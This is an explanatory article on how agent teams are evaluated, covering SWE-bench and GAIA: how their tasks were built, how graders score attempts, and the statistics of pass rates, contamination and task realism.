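# Benchmarks for multi-agent AI systems on web navigation, file reasoning and software engineering

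## What a benchmark score for an agent team is

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that repeatedly chooses an action, uses a tool such as a web browser or code editor, and reads the result before choosing again, until it stops. An agent team, usually called a "multi-agent system" in research papers, is a group of agents that divide a task and exchange messages. Developers commonly compare agent teams by their scores on public benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for grading each attempt. Three benchmarks recur in these comparisons. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) contains 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects, and an AI system must resolve each one by editing the project's code. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier et al., 2023) has 466 questions that call for web searches, attached files and other tools, and each question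 has one short correct answer. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao et al., 2024) has 643 tasks on 15 live websites, such as looking up a price on Amazon.

People who buy or build agent teams mostly want to know whether a team would be useful in their own work. Inferring that from a benchmark score takes several steps, and it helps to start with what an agent team does.

### One bug report, handled two ways

Suppose a user of an open-source calendar program reports that it crashes whenever someone exports an event with no end time. A language model alone can do little with this report beyond returning text. To act, it needs a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, prompts, memory and step limits. Many authors call this software a harness. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) write that the model has no memory across calls and no means of acting,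 while the harness calls the model in a loop, carries out the tool calls and manages the model's context, which is the text it receives at each step.

With a single agent, the scaffold might pass the model the bug report and a list of tools for searching files, editing them and running the project's tests. The model requests a search for the export function, and the scaffold runs the search and adds the result to the context. The model opens the file, finds a line that subtracts the start time from an end time that may be missing, and edits it. When it runs the tests, one fails, so it corrects its edit, runs the tests again and stops.

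The team produces a patch, a file that lists which lines of code to change. For the patch to reach users, someone has to open a pull request, a proposal to merge a code change into a project. According to *About pull requests*, from the code hosting site GitHub, automated checks run against the proposal, reviewers discuss it line by line, and its author can revise it before the merge. A maintainer, a person with authority to accept or refuse changes, makes the decision. Projects use the word "maintainer" loosely. In some, according to Open Source Guides' *Understanding governance for your growing project*, maintainers are the only people who can change the code directly, and in others they are the people named as maintainers in the project's introductory file. A maintainer of the calendar program might well refuse a patch that stops the crash, perhaps because it silently gives every open-ended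 event an end time of midnight.

The same report could also go to a team of three agents: a planner, a coder and a tester. The planner is the team's orchestrator, the agent that plans, hands out subtasks and assembles the answer. It tells the coder to find the export function and make it handle a missing end time. The coder goes through its own loop and returns an edit. The planner then asks the tester to try to break the edit. The tester writes a test with a repeating event that has no end time, the test fails, and the planner sends that result back to the coder.

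All three agents may run on the same model with different instructions. They count as separate agents because each has its own context. The tester, for example, receives only the messages that the planner passes on, not the coder's failed attempts. This separation can help because the tester starts without the coder's assumptions, but any fact that the coder discovers and leaves out of its message is lost to the others. The messages also require computation that a lone agent would not need.

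Actual orchestrators follow this pattern but keep more records. In Microsoft's *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), the orchestrator keeps one record of facts, guesses and the plan, and another of progress. At each step it judges whether the task is complete, whether the team is repeating itself and whether the team is making progress, and it chooses which member should act next and what instruction to give that member. When its count of stalled steps exceeds two, it revises the plan and all agents clear their contexts. It directs a web-browsing agent, a file-reading agent, a coding agent and a terminal. The terminal only runs code and contains no language model, so it is closer to a tool than to an agent.

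*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of team: those whose designers fix the roles and communication rules in advance, those whose design is adjusted by a search procedure, and those that create their members during the task.

### The score belongs to a whole configuration

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. For SWE-bench, the phenomenon is roughly the ability to repair software, and the task is to resolve a bug report or feature request. The metric is the pass rate, the share of tasks that the grader accepts as solved, which is often called the "resolve rate" in SWE-bench results. A system that solves 300 of 500 tasks has a pass rate of 60%.

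That 60% is a score for the model, the team's design, the tools and the limits on the run, all taken together. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes even a test of a single agent as a test of "the harness and the model working together". In tests by He and colleagues, a web agent had at most 15 steps per task, and each attempt to correct a failed action used up one of them. The same agent could score differently with a limit of 50 steps.

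Some recent benchmarks compare whole agent setups rather than models alone. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), which tests agents on financial requests, compares 18 "agent configurations", each a combination of model, harness and reasoning effort. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, appears in four different harnesses. Public rankings are starting to make the same distinction. The *GAIA Benchmark* page of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard has separate columns for the agent, its primary model, the total cost and the number of runs, and the same model occupies several rows with different scores. The project's paper, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), says the choice of scaffold can change both cost and accuracy.

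An agent team's benchmark score measures the whole configuration (model, scaffold, tools, step limit and number of attempts), so a higher score than a single agent's does not by itself show that using a team helped. Suppose a team of a planner, coder and tester scores 60% where an earlier single agent scored 50%. If the team also runs on a newer model, has a search tool that the single agent lacked, and may take three times as many steps, the ten points could come from any of these differences.

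### One attempt or the best of several

The number of attempts needs separate attention, because it can change a score without any change in the agent. Language models normally choose their words with some randomness, so the same configuration may fix the calendar bug on one run and fail on the next. Three measures deal with this differently. Pass@1 is the chance of success on a single attempt. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, then

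pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)^k and pass^k = q^k.

Anthropic applies the second formula with q = 0.75 and three attempts and gets about 42%. The first formula gives about 98% for the same agent on the same task.

Over a whole benchmark, pass@k and pass^k also depend on how successes are spread across tasks. Suppose two configurations both score 50% on one attempt. The first always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the other half, so its pass@3 and pass^3 are both 50%. The second has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt, so its pass@3 is 87.5% and its pass^3 is 12.5%. A single-attempt score cannot distinguish them, but a developer who uses the agent every day would quickly notice the difference.

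Under pass@k, the benchmark's grader checks every attempt, and one success is enough. A developer with three candidate patches for the calendar bug has no such grader and must choose one. Some scaffolds make this choice themselves by producing several patches, running their own tests and submitting one patch. That is a fair single submission, but it uses several times the computation, so its score is not comparable with that of an agent that tried once. An agent team also uses extra computation, and the obvious alternative is to use that computation for repeated attempts by one agent.

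### How much of a pass rate is chance

A benchmark contains only some of the tasks that it might have contained. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats its questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen set, and the pass rate as an estimate of how the system would do on all of them. Each task contributes a 1 or a 0. If the true pass rate is p, one such result has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n independent results has variance p(1 − p)/n. The standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is the square root:

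SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

In practice, the observed pass rate is the estimate of p. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of it. The standard error is largest at p = 0.5, and the figures below use that value for the task sets that appear most often in comparisons. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of SWE-bench that human reviewers screened.

| Task set | Tasks (n) | Standard error at p = 0.5 | 95% interval |
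|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, public validation set | 165 | 3.9 points | ± 7.6 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 2.2 points | ± 4.4 points |
| WebVoyager | 643 | 2.0 points | ± 3.9 points |

At a pass rate of 90% the standard errors shrink to about 2.3, 1.3 and 1.2 points.

The gap between two systems' scores includes the uncertainty in both. If the systems ran on separate samples of tasks, the standard error of the gap is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or about 5.5 points when each scores near 50% on 165 questions. Usually, though, both systems attempt the same tasks and tend to fail the same ones. Miller recommends comparing them task by task, which removes the noise the two scores share. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two systems' results, the standard error falls from 5.5 points to 3.9.

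*Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) uses a test that counts only the tasks on which two configurations disagree. If the two are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one. Five disagreements would then all favour the same configuration 6.25% of the time, and six would do so 3.1% of the time, which is below the customary 5% threshold. A lead must therefore be at least six tasks before the test can confirm it. That is 3.6 percentage points on GAIA's 165 questions, 1.2 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.9 on WebVoyager. The required lead grows if each configuration solves some tasks that the other misses. When a gap fails the test, the paper calls the pair "unresolved", meaning that there is too little evidence to separate them, not that they are equal.

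Averaging several attempts at each task, rather than keeping the best one, reduces only the noise that comes from the agent's own variation. In Miller's worked example, where the chance of solving a task is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks, a second attempt cuts the variance by a third. Further attempts can cut it by at most two thirds in total, because the rest comes from the choice of tasks. The formula also assumes that tasks are independent. SWE-bench draws on 12 projects and WebVoyager on 15 websites, so an agent that cannot handle one site may fail dozens of tasks together, and the true uncertainty is probably larger than the table shows.

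### Four inferences between a score and useful work

More tasks and more runs make a pass rate more precise, but it still measures only performance on the benchmark. Concluding from it that an agent team would be useful at work requires four assumptions, any of which can be false while the others are true: that the grader is right, that the agents did not have the answers beforehand, that working as a team contributed to the score beyond the model and the extra computation, and that the tasks resemble the work.

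*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) calls a grader's correctness "outcome validity", meaning that a task receives a pass if and only if the agent completed it. Code-based graders, such as software tests or a comparison with a stored answer, need little compute and give repeatable results, but they can reject a valid solution in an unexpected form or accept a wrong one that they don't check closely. A judge model, which is a language model that decides whether another agent completed a task, handles open-ended answers better, but its verdicts can vary between runs and need calibration against human judgement. Passing wrong solutions raises the reported score, while failing right ones lowers it. If a system solves half of its tasks, and the grader passes 10% of the wrong solutions and fails 4% of the right ones, the reported pass rate will be 0.5 ×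 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.10, or 53%. Adding more tasks will not correct this error.

The tasks or their solutions may have been in the training data of an agent's model, a problem known as contamination, or the agent may find the solutions during the test, for instance on a web page. Both are risks for public benchmarks, especially those built from public material. The designers of the three benchmarks knew this. Mialon and colleagues wrote questions whose answers should not appear in plain text online, and withheld the answers to 300 of the 466. Jimenez and colleagues pointed out that their method could keep supplying tasks created after a model's training date. Such precautions weaken over time as solutions spread and newer models train on newer text.

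Crediting a score to the team requires a comparison in which little else changes. Fu and colleagues define "workflow lift" as the change in accuracy and cost when a team replaces a single agent while the model, tools, step limits, answer format and grader stay the same. In their set-up, the step limits apply to each run of a shared controller, and a team may start that controller as often as its design requires, so equal step limits do not mean equal computation. A stricter test would give the single agent the same total budget, to spend on longer work or repeated attempts. This matters more to a developer deciding whether to build a planner, a coder and a tester than to a buyer with a finished product, who may not care which part of it produced the score.

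The resemblance between benchmark tasks and real work is the hardest of the four to establish using the benchmark alone. Bean and colleagues use the term "ecological validity" for a test's relevance to real-world settings, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that a benchmark can reproduce the same score reliably while covering too little of what it is meant to measure. In the calendar project, a benchmark task would start with the bug report and end when the tests pass. The developer also has to decide whether the bug is worth fixing and ask the user what the export should contain, and isn't finished until a maintainer has read the pull request and accepted the code. The direct way to check the resemblance is to compare scores with outcomes outside the benchmark, such as maintainers' decisions on the same patches or the hours developers spend with and without the agent.

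## SWE-bench: repairing real GitHub issues, 2023–2024

Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-bench from the public record of repairs to open-source projects on GitHub. In these projects, a user opens an issue to report a bug or request a feature. A developer responds with a pull request, often including new tests, and a maintainer merges it. For each merged repair, they restored the code to its state before the repair and used the developer's tests to grade new attempts at it.

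### From pull requests to tasks

The researchers chose 12 widely downloaded Python packages and collected all 93,139 of their pull requests. They kept the 11,407 that had been merged, resolved an issue and changed a test file. They then ran each pull request's tests before and after applying the developer's fix, and kept only those where the project installed and ran properly and at least one test went from failing to passing. They also excluded pull requests whose tests called a function or class introduced by the fix, because someone reading only the issue would be unlikely to guess its name. This left 2,294 tasks, about one for every forty pull requests collected.

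The filters make automatic grading possible, but they exclude repairs that came without tests and redesigns that nobody opened an issue for. The projects also contributed very different numbers of tasks. Django, a framework for building websites, supplied 850, the algebra library SymPy supplied 386, and the web framework Flask supplied 11.

The issues average 195 words and the codebases 438,000 lines. A typical reference fix, the human-written change that originally resolved the issue, edits about 15 lines in a single function. The mean is higher, at 32.8 lines across 1.7 files, because a few fixes are much larger.

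An agent receives the text of the issue and the complete code as it stood before the fix. It does not receive the reference fix, the discussion in the pull request or the tests that came with it. These limits apply to every member of an agent team, so a tester agent can write its own tests but cannot see the tests used for scoring. A project's version history can also reveal the fix, because it contains all later changes. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, the research organisation Epoch AI deletes all history after the date of the issue and cuts off network access when it runs the benchmark.

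### How the grader reaches a verdict

The agent submits a patch, and software does the rest:

1. It resets the project to the code before the fix and installs it with suitable versions of Python and the other packages it needs.
2. It adds the tests from the original pull request.
3. It applies the agent's patch. If the patch does not apply, the software tries to repair its formatting and applies it again.
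4. It runs all the tests in the files that the original pull request changed.
5. It compares the results with two lists of tests that the researchers recorded when they built the task.

Each task has two lists of tests. The fail-to-pass tests failed on the old code and passed with the reference fix, so they check whether a patch resolves the issue. The pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the fix, so they check that a patch has not broken something that used to work. About 60% of tasks have only one fail-to-pass test, and the median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests.

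The task counts as solved only if every test on both lists passes. A test with no result counts as a failure, and a patch that cannot be applied scores zero. In one of the original experiments, Anthropic's Claude 2 produced 1,078 patches that could be applied, and 110 solved their tasks. Another 26 passed all the fail-to-pass tests but broke something else, and 35 passed only some of them. These 61 counted as failures, as did the hundreds of patches that made no progress.

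### One task from issue to verdict

One task comes from Astropy, a Python library for astronomy that can read data files written for a plotting program called QDP. A user reported that Astropy crashed on a file whose first line was `read serr 1 2`, a command that marks which columns have error values. Astropy recognised the command only in capital letters, while QDP itself accepts either case. The user pointed out that people often write these files by hand, supplied a two-line file that reproduced the crash, and asked that Astropy stop requiring capitals.

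Claude 2 received the issue along with the file that needed editing. It lower-cased the pattern that Astropy used to recognise the command, changing `READ [TS]ERR` to `read [ts]err`. The user's file now matched the pattern, but files with the command in capitals no longer did.

The developer's reference fix changed two lines. One change made the matching ignore case, and the other made Astropy accept "no" as well as "NO" as the mark for a missing value, a detail the user had not mentioned.

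The grader had one fail-to-pass test and eight pass-to-pass tests for this task. Claude 2's patch failed the fail-to-pass test and also broke existing behaviour, so the task counted as unsolved. The model wrote the patch in one go, with no way to run the code. An agent that could run Astropy's existing tests would probably have detected the broken behaviour and tried again.

Claude 2 did better on a task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, where a user had reported that a regression method crashed on true/false input. The model wrote a small function to convert the values to numbers. The reference fix was simpler and only added an argument to an existing function call so that it would do the conversion. Claude 2's patch passed all the tests, so Jimenez and colleagues counted the task as solved, but they noted that the patch was less efficient and might not fit the project's style.

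### The first scores

In October 2023, Jimenez and colleagues published scores for language models that were not running as agents. A keyword search picked out files that seemed relevant to the issue, and the model read them and wrote a patch. Claude 2 did best, solving 1.96% of tasks, while ChatGPT-3.5 solved 0.17%. When the researchers instead supplied exactly the files that the reference fix had edited, Claude 2 solved 4.8%. Finding the right files was therefore an obstacle, but the models usually failed even when given those files.

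Letting the model explore the code and run it helped much more. The same group's SWE-agent, a scaffold with tools for searching, viewing and editing files, scored 12.47%, according to the SWE-bench website. By August 2024 the best agents had reached 20% on the full benchmark and 43% on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 more self-contained tasks. Scores depended heavily on the scaffold. On Lite, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early search-based scaffold and 28.3% with a later one called CodeR.

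Those numbers are now out of date. In September 2026, the *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard from Vals AI, a company that tests models, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%. SWE-bench Verified is the screened set on which most developers have reported results since 2024. Claude Opus 5 reached its score as a single agent whose only tool was a command line. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new releases because so many models score near the top.

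### Why OpenAI screened the tasks

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track how well its models could work on their own, as part of its risk policy, the Preparedness Framework. If a benchmark underestimates a model, a risky capability could go unnoticed. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes three faults that lowered scores. Some tests were so specific that they rejected correct solutions. Some issues were too vague for an agent to know what the developers wanted. Some software environments were so fragile that tests failed whatever the patch contained.

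One scikit-learn task had both of the first two faults. A user noticed that a function accepted a setting called `copy` but ignored it, and ended the issue by asking, "Is there anything I am missing?" An agent might reasonably make the setting work or remove it. The project's developers kept it and added a warning that it would disappear in a later version. The fail-to-pass test checks for the exact wording of that warning, including two version numbers. The developers settled on the wording in the pull request's discussion, which the agent cannot read. The earlier filter for invented function names could not catch this problem because the test called no new functions.

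OpenAI worked with 93 software developers who knew Python to review 1,699 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench's 2,294. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how badly the issue was underspecified and how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded any task that at least one developer rated 2 or 3 on either question.

The reviewers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI removed these tasks and those with other serious problems, 68.3% in all, which left about 540. To make a set of 500, it kept as many as possible of the tasks that reviewers expected to take more than an hour and chose the rest at random. OpenAI acknowledged that the filtering probably removed some good tasks, so the 68.3% is not an estimate of the share of tasks that were impossible.

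The reviewers were looking for tasks like one they kept from SymPy, in which a user reported that a function crashed on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The test checks that the function now handles the same expression, so anyone who fixes the reported problem will pass.

OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified with the best open-source scaffold that OpenAI tried, compared with 16% of the original benchmark. Part of this increase could reflect easier tasks. Reviewers expected 77.8% of the original tasks to take an experienced engineer less than an hour, compared with more than 90% of those in SWE-bench Verified. However, when OpenAI compared tasks with similar time estimates, scores had risen within each group too, so the larger share of quick tasks does not explain the whole increase.

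GPT-4o's improvement is good evidence that the screening removed tasks that agents had failed unfairly, but it does not show that all the discarded tasks were unfair. Some of the improvement may come from removing vague issues, which are harder to resolve than clear ones with the same time estimate. A developer can often resolve a vague issue by asking the person who wrote it.

To make the fragile test environments more reliable, SWE-bench moved to Docker in June 2024, according to its team's timeline. Docker packages a program with the exact software it depends on, so that tests run the same way on different machines. SWE-bench Verified came with a new grading harness based on Docker. Epoch AI still leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks in Verified because they do not run reliably on its computers, for example because a test needs network access. OpenAI reported GPT-5's score on 477 tasks and Anthropic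 reported Claude 3.7 Sonnet's on 489, so scores on SWE-bench Verified do not always cover the same tasks.

### What the 500 tasks contain

Brand and Denain (2025) give the fullest description of the set in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for Epoch AI. They found that most tasks are small. The table shows the reviewers' time estimates, the average number of lines that the reference fix changed, and the pass rates that Vals AI measured for two models with the same scaffold.

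| Estimated time for an engineer | Tasks | Average lines changed | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 5 | 84% | 98% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 14 | 65% | 97% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 50 | 26% | 90% |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | not reported | 33% | 100% |

Only 45 tasks are estimated to take more than an hour. The estimates were a good guide to difficulty for GPT-5, released in 2025, whose pass rate fell from 84% on the quickest tasks to 26% on those of one to four hours. A system could still score above 70% overall while failing most of the longer tasks, because there were so few of them. Claude Opus 5 solves nearly every task in all four groups, but only three tasks are estimated to take more than four hours, which is far too few to show much about work of that length.

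The estimates are also rough. They assume an experienced engineer who already knows the project and can work out the solution. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, had engineers attempt six of the tasks for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Four had estimates of under 15 minutes, but the engineers needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes for them. Brand and Denain caution that six tasks are a tiny sample and that nobody recorded how well these engineers knew the projects. An engineer new to a codebase may spend an hour finding code that a regular contributor would go to directly.

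Bug fixes make up 87% of the set, according to an analysis by Amazon that Brand and Denain cite. Another 9% are feature requests, and 4% are refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does. *One to More, More to One* (2026) found the same share of bug fixes and reported that 86.2% of the tasks involve changes to a single file. In SWE-bench Pro, a later and harder benchmark, bug fixes account for only 47.3%.

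Brand and Denain attribute this pattern to how the tasks were chosen. The original filters favoured small, isolated bugs, because their fixes are the most likely to come with a matching issue and a neat test. OpenAI's reviewers then removed tasks with unclear descriptions, including some that an engineer with more context might have solved. Both steps made the grading fairer but also reduced the variety of tasks.

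The tasks are also concentrated in a few well-known projects. Django accounts for nearly half of them, and the five largest projects account for more than 80%. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. A high score can therefore depend heavily on a model's familiarity with Django, whose code and documentation are widely available online. A company with a private codebase, its own conventions and little public documentation has good reason to expect a lower success rate.

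### How realistic the set-up is

Despite these limits, Brand and Denain argue that SWE-bench Verified is far closer to real programming than tests made of short, self-contained puzzles. Real users wrote the issues about problems they had run into. The agent starts with the issue and the code that a maintainer would have had at the time, and has to find the right place in a large project before it can change anything. Coding tools such as Cursor and Claude Code require much the same skills.

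Some issues already contain a suggested fix. Aleithan and colleagues called this "solution leak" and considered such tasks unrealistically easy. Brand and Denain also defend these tasks, replying that many projects ask users to suggest a fix when they report a bug, so an agent at work would often receive the same help. They seem right that the tasks are realistic. But an agent that carries out a user's suggestion has not shown that it could diagnose the bug alone, and a single pass rate combines these successes with those in which the agent found the fix itself.

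They also argue that most of the tasks are sound. Of the 85 tasks that none of the five best systems on the leaderboard had solved, they examined 40 by hand and judged 14 invalid. If the same proportion holds for all 85, about 30 tasks, or 6% of the benchmark, are faulty. Assuming a similar rate among tasks that only one or two systems had solved brings the total to about 10%. They put the likely range at 5% to 10%. Because this method starts from tasks that systems fail, it can only find faults that make a task too hard, and would miss a test that lets a wrong patch through.

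Brand and Denain concluded that near-perfect scores would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects on their own, but they also rated the risk of contamination as high. Scores have since become near-perfect. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported flawed tests and signs that models had seen the solutions in training, and the company stopped publishing its scores on the benchmark.

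### What the format leaves out

Even with sound tasks and no leaked answers, SWE-bench would cover only part of a repair, because an agent cannot ask anyone questions during a task. A developer who read the scikit-learn issue about the ignored `copy` setting could have asked the maintainers whether they wanted the setting to work, but an agent has to guess. OpenAI's reviewers kept many issues that needed clarification out of SWE-bench Verified, so a score on that benchmark is weak evidence of how an agent handles a vague request. *RealSWE* (2026) addresses this gap by rewriting tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro as more realistic user requests, with different combinations of the information in the original issue.

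SWE-bench also has no code review. No one asks the agent to reuse an existing function, as a maintainer might, or to revise its patch in response to a comment. Maintainers who reviewed patches that had passed the tests would have rejected many of them, as the title of METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) indicates.

Most serious repairs include writing tests, but SWE-bench gives agents no credit for it. Every task comes from a pull request whose developer changed the project's tests. An agent may write tests to check its own work, but only the original developer's tests determine whether its patch passes. Epoch AI tells agents not to modify the existing tests, because a patch that changes the tests' expected results could be sensible and still fail.

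SWE-bench also leaves out deployment. Once the tests have run, nobody releases the new version, watches for errors or withdraws the change if a customer's system stops working. A patch that passes every test may still slow a web service down under heavy traffic.

Finally, each SWE-bench task starts from a fixed copy of the project that no one else edits while the agent works. In a busy project, a colleague may change the same function in the meantime, and someone then has to reconcile the two changes. Agent teams could face the same difficulty if several members edited the code at once, but they have little reason to do so on SWE-bench. A planner, a coder and a tester can divide up the search, the repair and the checking, but a second coder has almost nothing to do when the repair is 14 lines in one file.

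## GAIA: questions that need files, tools and the web, 2023

GAIA, short for General AI Assistants, gives a team of agents more work to divide than a 14-line code repair does. Most of its questions require combining several pieces of information, so one agent could search the web while another reads a spreadsheet or transcribes a recording.

Mialon and colleagues at Meta, the AI-hosting company Hugging Face and the AutoGPT project released GAIA in November 2023. At the time, many benchmark designers were responding to better models by writing questions that were harder for people, often at the level of professional exams. Models soon did well on these tests, and the most ambitious tasks, such as writing a whole book, were hard for anyone to grade. Mialon and colleagues wanted questions that people would find easy to understand but laborious to answer, with answers that were quick to check.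 They compared this with "proof of work" in computing, where a solution takes a lot of computation to find but very little to verify.

One example question in GAIA asks for the actual enrolment in a clinical trial on the bacterium *H. pylori* in acne patients, as listed on the website of the US National Institutes of Health. The question's writer recorded eight steps, including finding the site, searching it, switching to clinical trials, checking the trial's dates and opening a table. The answer, 90, took eight minutes to find. The question requires no medical knowledge, but an agent that picks a similar trial will get the wrong number.

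### How the questions were made and sorted

Mialon and colleagues wrote the first questions themselves and paid annotators to write more. The annotators had to choose answers that did not appear in plain text online and would not change over time. Questions that relied on a page that might change often included a date or version. Two other annotators then answered each question independently. Of 623 draft questions, 68% were sound as written, and the researchers repaired or removed the rest. The share of sound drafts fell from 75% at the easiest level to 47% at the hardest, which suggests that it is harder to guarantee a single correct answer when a question has many steps.

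The researchers sorted the finished questions into three levels according to how many steps and tools the annotators had used:

| Level | Steps and tools | All questions | Public validation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No more than 5 steps, with one tool or none | 146 | 53 |
| 2 | Roughly 5 to 10 steps, combining different tools | 245 | 86 |
| 3 | Any number of steps and tools | 75 | 26 |

These definitions are loose. The clinical trial question is in Level 1 despite its eight steps, and an AI system may take different steps from the annotator's.

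Anyone who accepts the conditions on Hugging Face's *GAIA dataset* page can download all the questions and the answers to the validation set, but not the answers to the test set. The original paper listed 166 validation questions and 300 test questions, but the released files contain 165 and 301, according to *SCOPE* (2025), a paper on improving agents' prompts. Most researchers report results on the validation set because they can grade it themselves. *Agent KB* (2025), which tests a shared memory for agents, also gives comparability with earlier work as a reason. The validation set has so few Level 3 questions that each is worth 3.8 percentage points of the Level 3 score.

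### What the attached files require

Mialon and colleagues counted 109 attached files of 17 types. If each file belongs to a different question, about 23% of the questions have an attachment. Their chart shows the "initial" distribution, so the final number may differ slightly.

| Type of file | Files | What an agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets and data tables (xlsx, csv) | 35 | Identify the relevant rows and columns and calculate with them |
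| Documents, text and slides (pdf, txt, docx, pptx) | 32 | Extract the text and find the relevant passage or table |
| Images (png, jpg) | 25 | Read text and numbers in the picture or recognise what it shows |
| Audio (mp3, m4a) | 8 | Transcribe the recording and pick out the details requested |
| Other, including archives, code and video | 9 | Unpack or convert the file before reading it |

The annotators listed web browsing as a requirement for 355 questions, more than any other requirement. They listed file reading for 129 questions, which is more than the number of attachments because some questions lead to files on the web.

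The dataset supplies only the question and the location of the file, so the scaffold has to provide a way to open it. The system in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), for example, has five tools on GAIA: web search, web page reading, code execution, image analysis and audio processing. An agent usually handles a spreadsheet best by writing a short program, because language models can make mistakes when they add long columns of figures directly. The agent still has to decide which figures the program should include.

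Converting other file types to text can lose information before the agent starts reasoning. Software that extracts the text of a PDF may run two columns together or separate a number from its heading. A transcription tool may get a name wrong, and an agent that works only from the transcript cannot detect the error. If a separate tool describes an image in words, the description may omit the detail needed to answer the question. One Level 2 question includes a picture of a pint of ice cream, and the agent must calculate how far the ice cream's butterfat content is above or below the US federal standard, as Wikipedia reported it in 2020. The agent has to get the product's details from the picture and find the standard in the right version of the article. If it misread a digit in the picture, its result would be wrong even if it found the right standard.

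Some researchers avoid these difficulties by leaving questions out. *ReThinker* (2026), which tests a method for scientific reasoning, uses 103 text-only questions from the validation set: 39 at Level 1, 52 at Level 2 and 12 at Level 3. A score on this subset is not comparable with one on all 165 questions, and it does not show whether a system can handle images or sound.

### One spreadsheet question, step by step

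Mialon and colleagues published a question about an Excel file that lists a fast-food chain's sales of each menu item. It asks for the total sales of food, excluding drinks, in US dollars with two decimal places. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier in 2023, answered it correctly using a mode that could run code. The work consists of five steps:

1. Load the spreadsheet into a program.
2. Read the column names, which include burgers, hot dogs, salads, fries, ice cream and soda.
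3. Decide which columns are food. Soda is a drink, so it has to be left out.
4. Add up all the rows in the five food columns, then add the five totals together.
5. Report the result in the requested format, as $89706.00.

An agent that overlooks the soda column in step 3 and adds up every sales column will get a total that is too high. Its program will still run without an error and return a plausible dollar amount with two decimal places. If the agent reads only the first few rows in step 2 and assumes they are the whole file, its total will be too low, again without any warning.

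An agent team can make this mistake harder to detect. Suppose a file-reading agent adds up all the columns and gives the orchestrator only a figure for "total sales". The orchestrator has not seen the spreadsheet, so it cannot tell that the figure includes soda. If the message also listed the columns, the orchestrator could check them against the question.

Longer questions provide more opportunities for such errors. One Level 3 question starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The agent must identify the one who appears smaller, find his astronaut group, and work out which member spent the least time in space, ignoring those who never flew. The correct answer, "White; 5876", gives that astronaut's surname and his minutes in space. An agent that misidentifies the man in the photograph may research the wrong group, even if it makes no other mistakes.

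If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and never corrects an error, it will complete 5 steps correctly 77% of the time, 10 steps 60% and 20 steps 36%. Real agents can do better by checking their work. In the original experiments, GPT-4 with web tools sometimes backtracked or rewrote a search that had returned nothing useful.

### Quasi-exact match

GAIA grades by quasi-exact match, which means the agent's answer must equal the reference answer after simple normalisation. Under a standard prompt, the agent must end with "FINAL ANSWER" and a number, a few words or a comma-separated list. The scoring code, which Hugging Face publishes, then compares the two answers using rules that depend on the reference answer's type.

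- For a number, the code deletes dollar signs, percent signs and commas, and requires the remaining value to equal the reference exactly. "$89706.00" and "89,706" both match 89706.00, but "89706 dollars" fails because the code cannot convert it to a number.
- For a string, the code deletes spaces and punctuation and ignores capital letters, so "sea gull" matches "seagull". It does not recognise synonyms or abbreviations.
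- For a list, the code splits both answers at every comma and semicolon. The lists must have the same length, and each item must match the one in the same position.

These rules can reject answers that a person would accept. One question asks for the city where a museum collection of insect specimens ended up, with the name written without abbreviations. The reference answer is "Saint Petersburg". An agent that answers "St. Petersburg" fails because it ignored the instruction about abbreviations, even though it found the right city.

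The astronaut question is a less defensible case. In the November 2023 version of the paper, it included an instruction to use commas as thousands separators. An agent that followed it would write "White; 5,876", which the code would split into "White", "5" and "876". The reference answer has only two items, so the correct answer would fail. Mialon and colleagues dropped the instruction from the version they presented at a conference in 2024.

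An agent can also pass with a wrong method. A Level 1 question quoted in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) asks how many thousand hours the runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to cover the distance to the Moon at his record marathon pace. It specifies the Moon's minimum distance at its closest approach, about 356,400 km, and rounding to the nearest 1,000 hours. At roughly 21 km per hour, the journey takes about 17,000 hours, but any distance between about 346,500 and 367,500 km gives the same rounded result. An agent that ignored the instruction and used the Moon's average distance at closest approach, about 363,000 km, would still pass.

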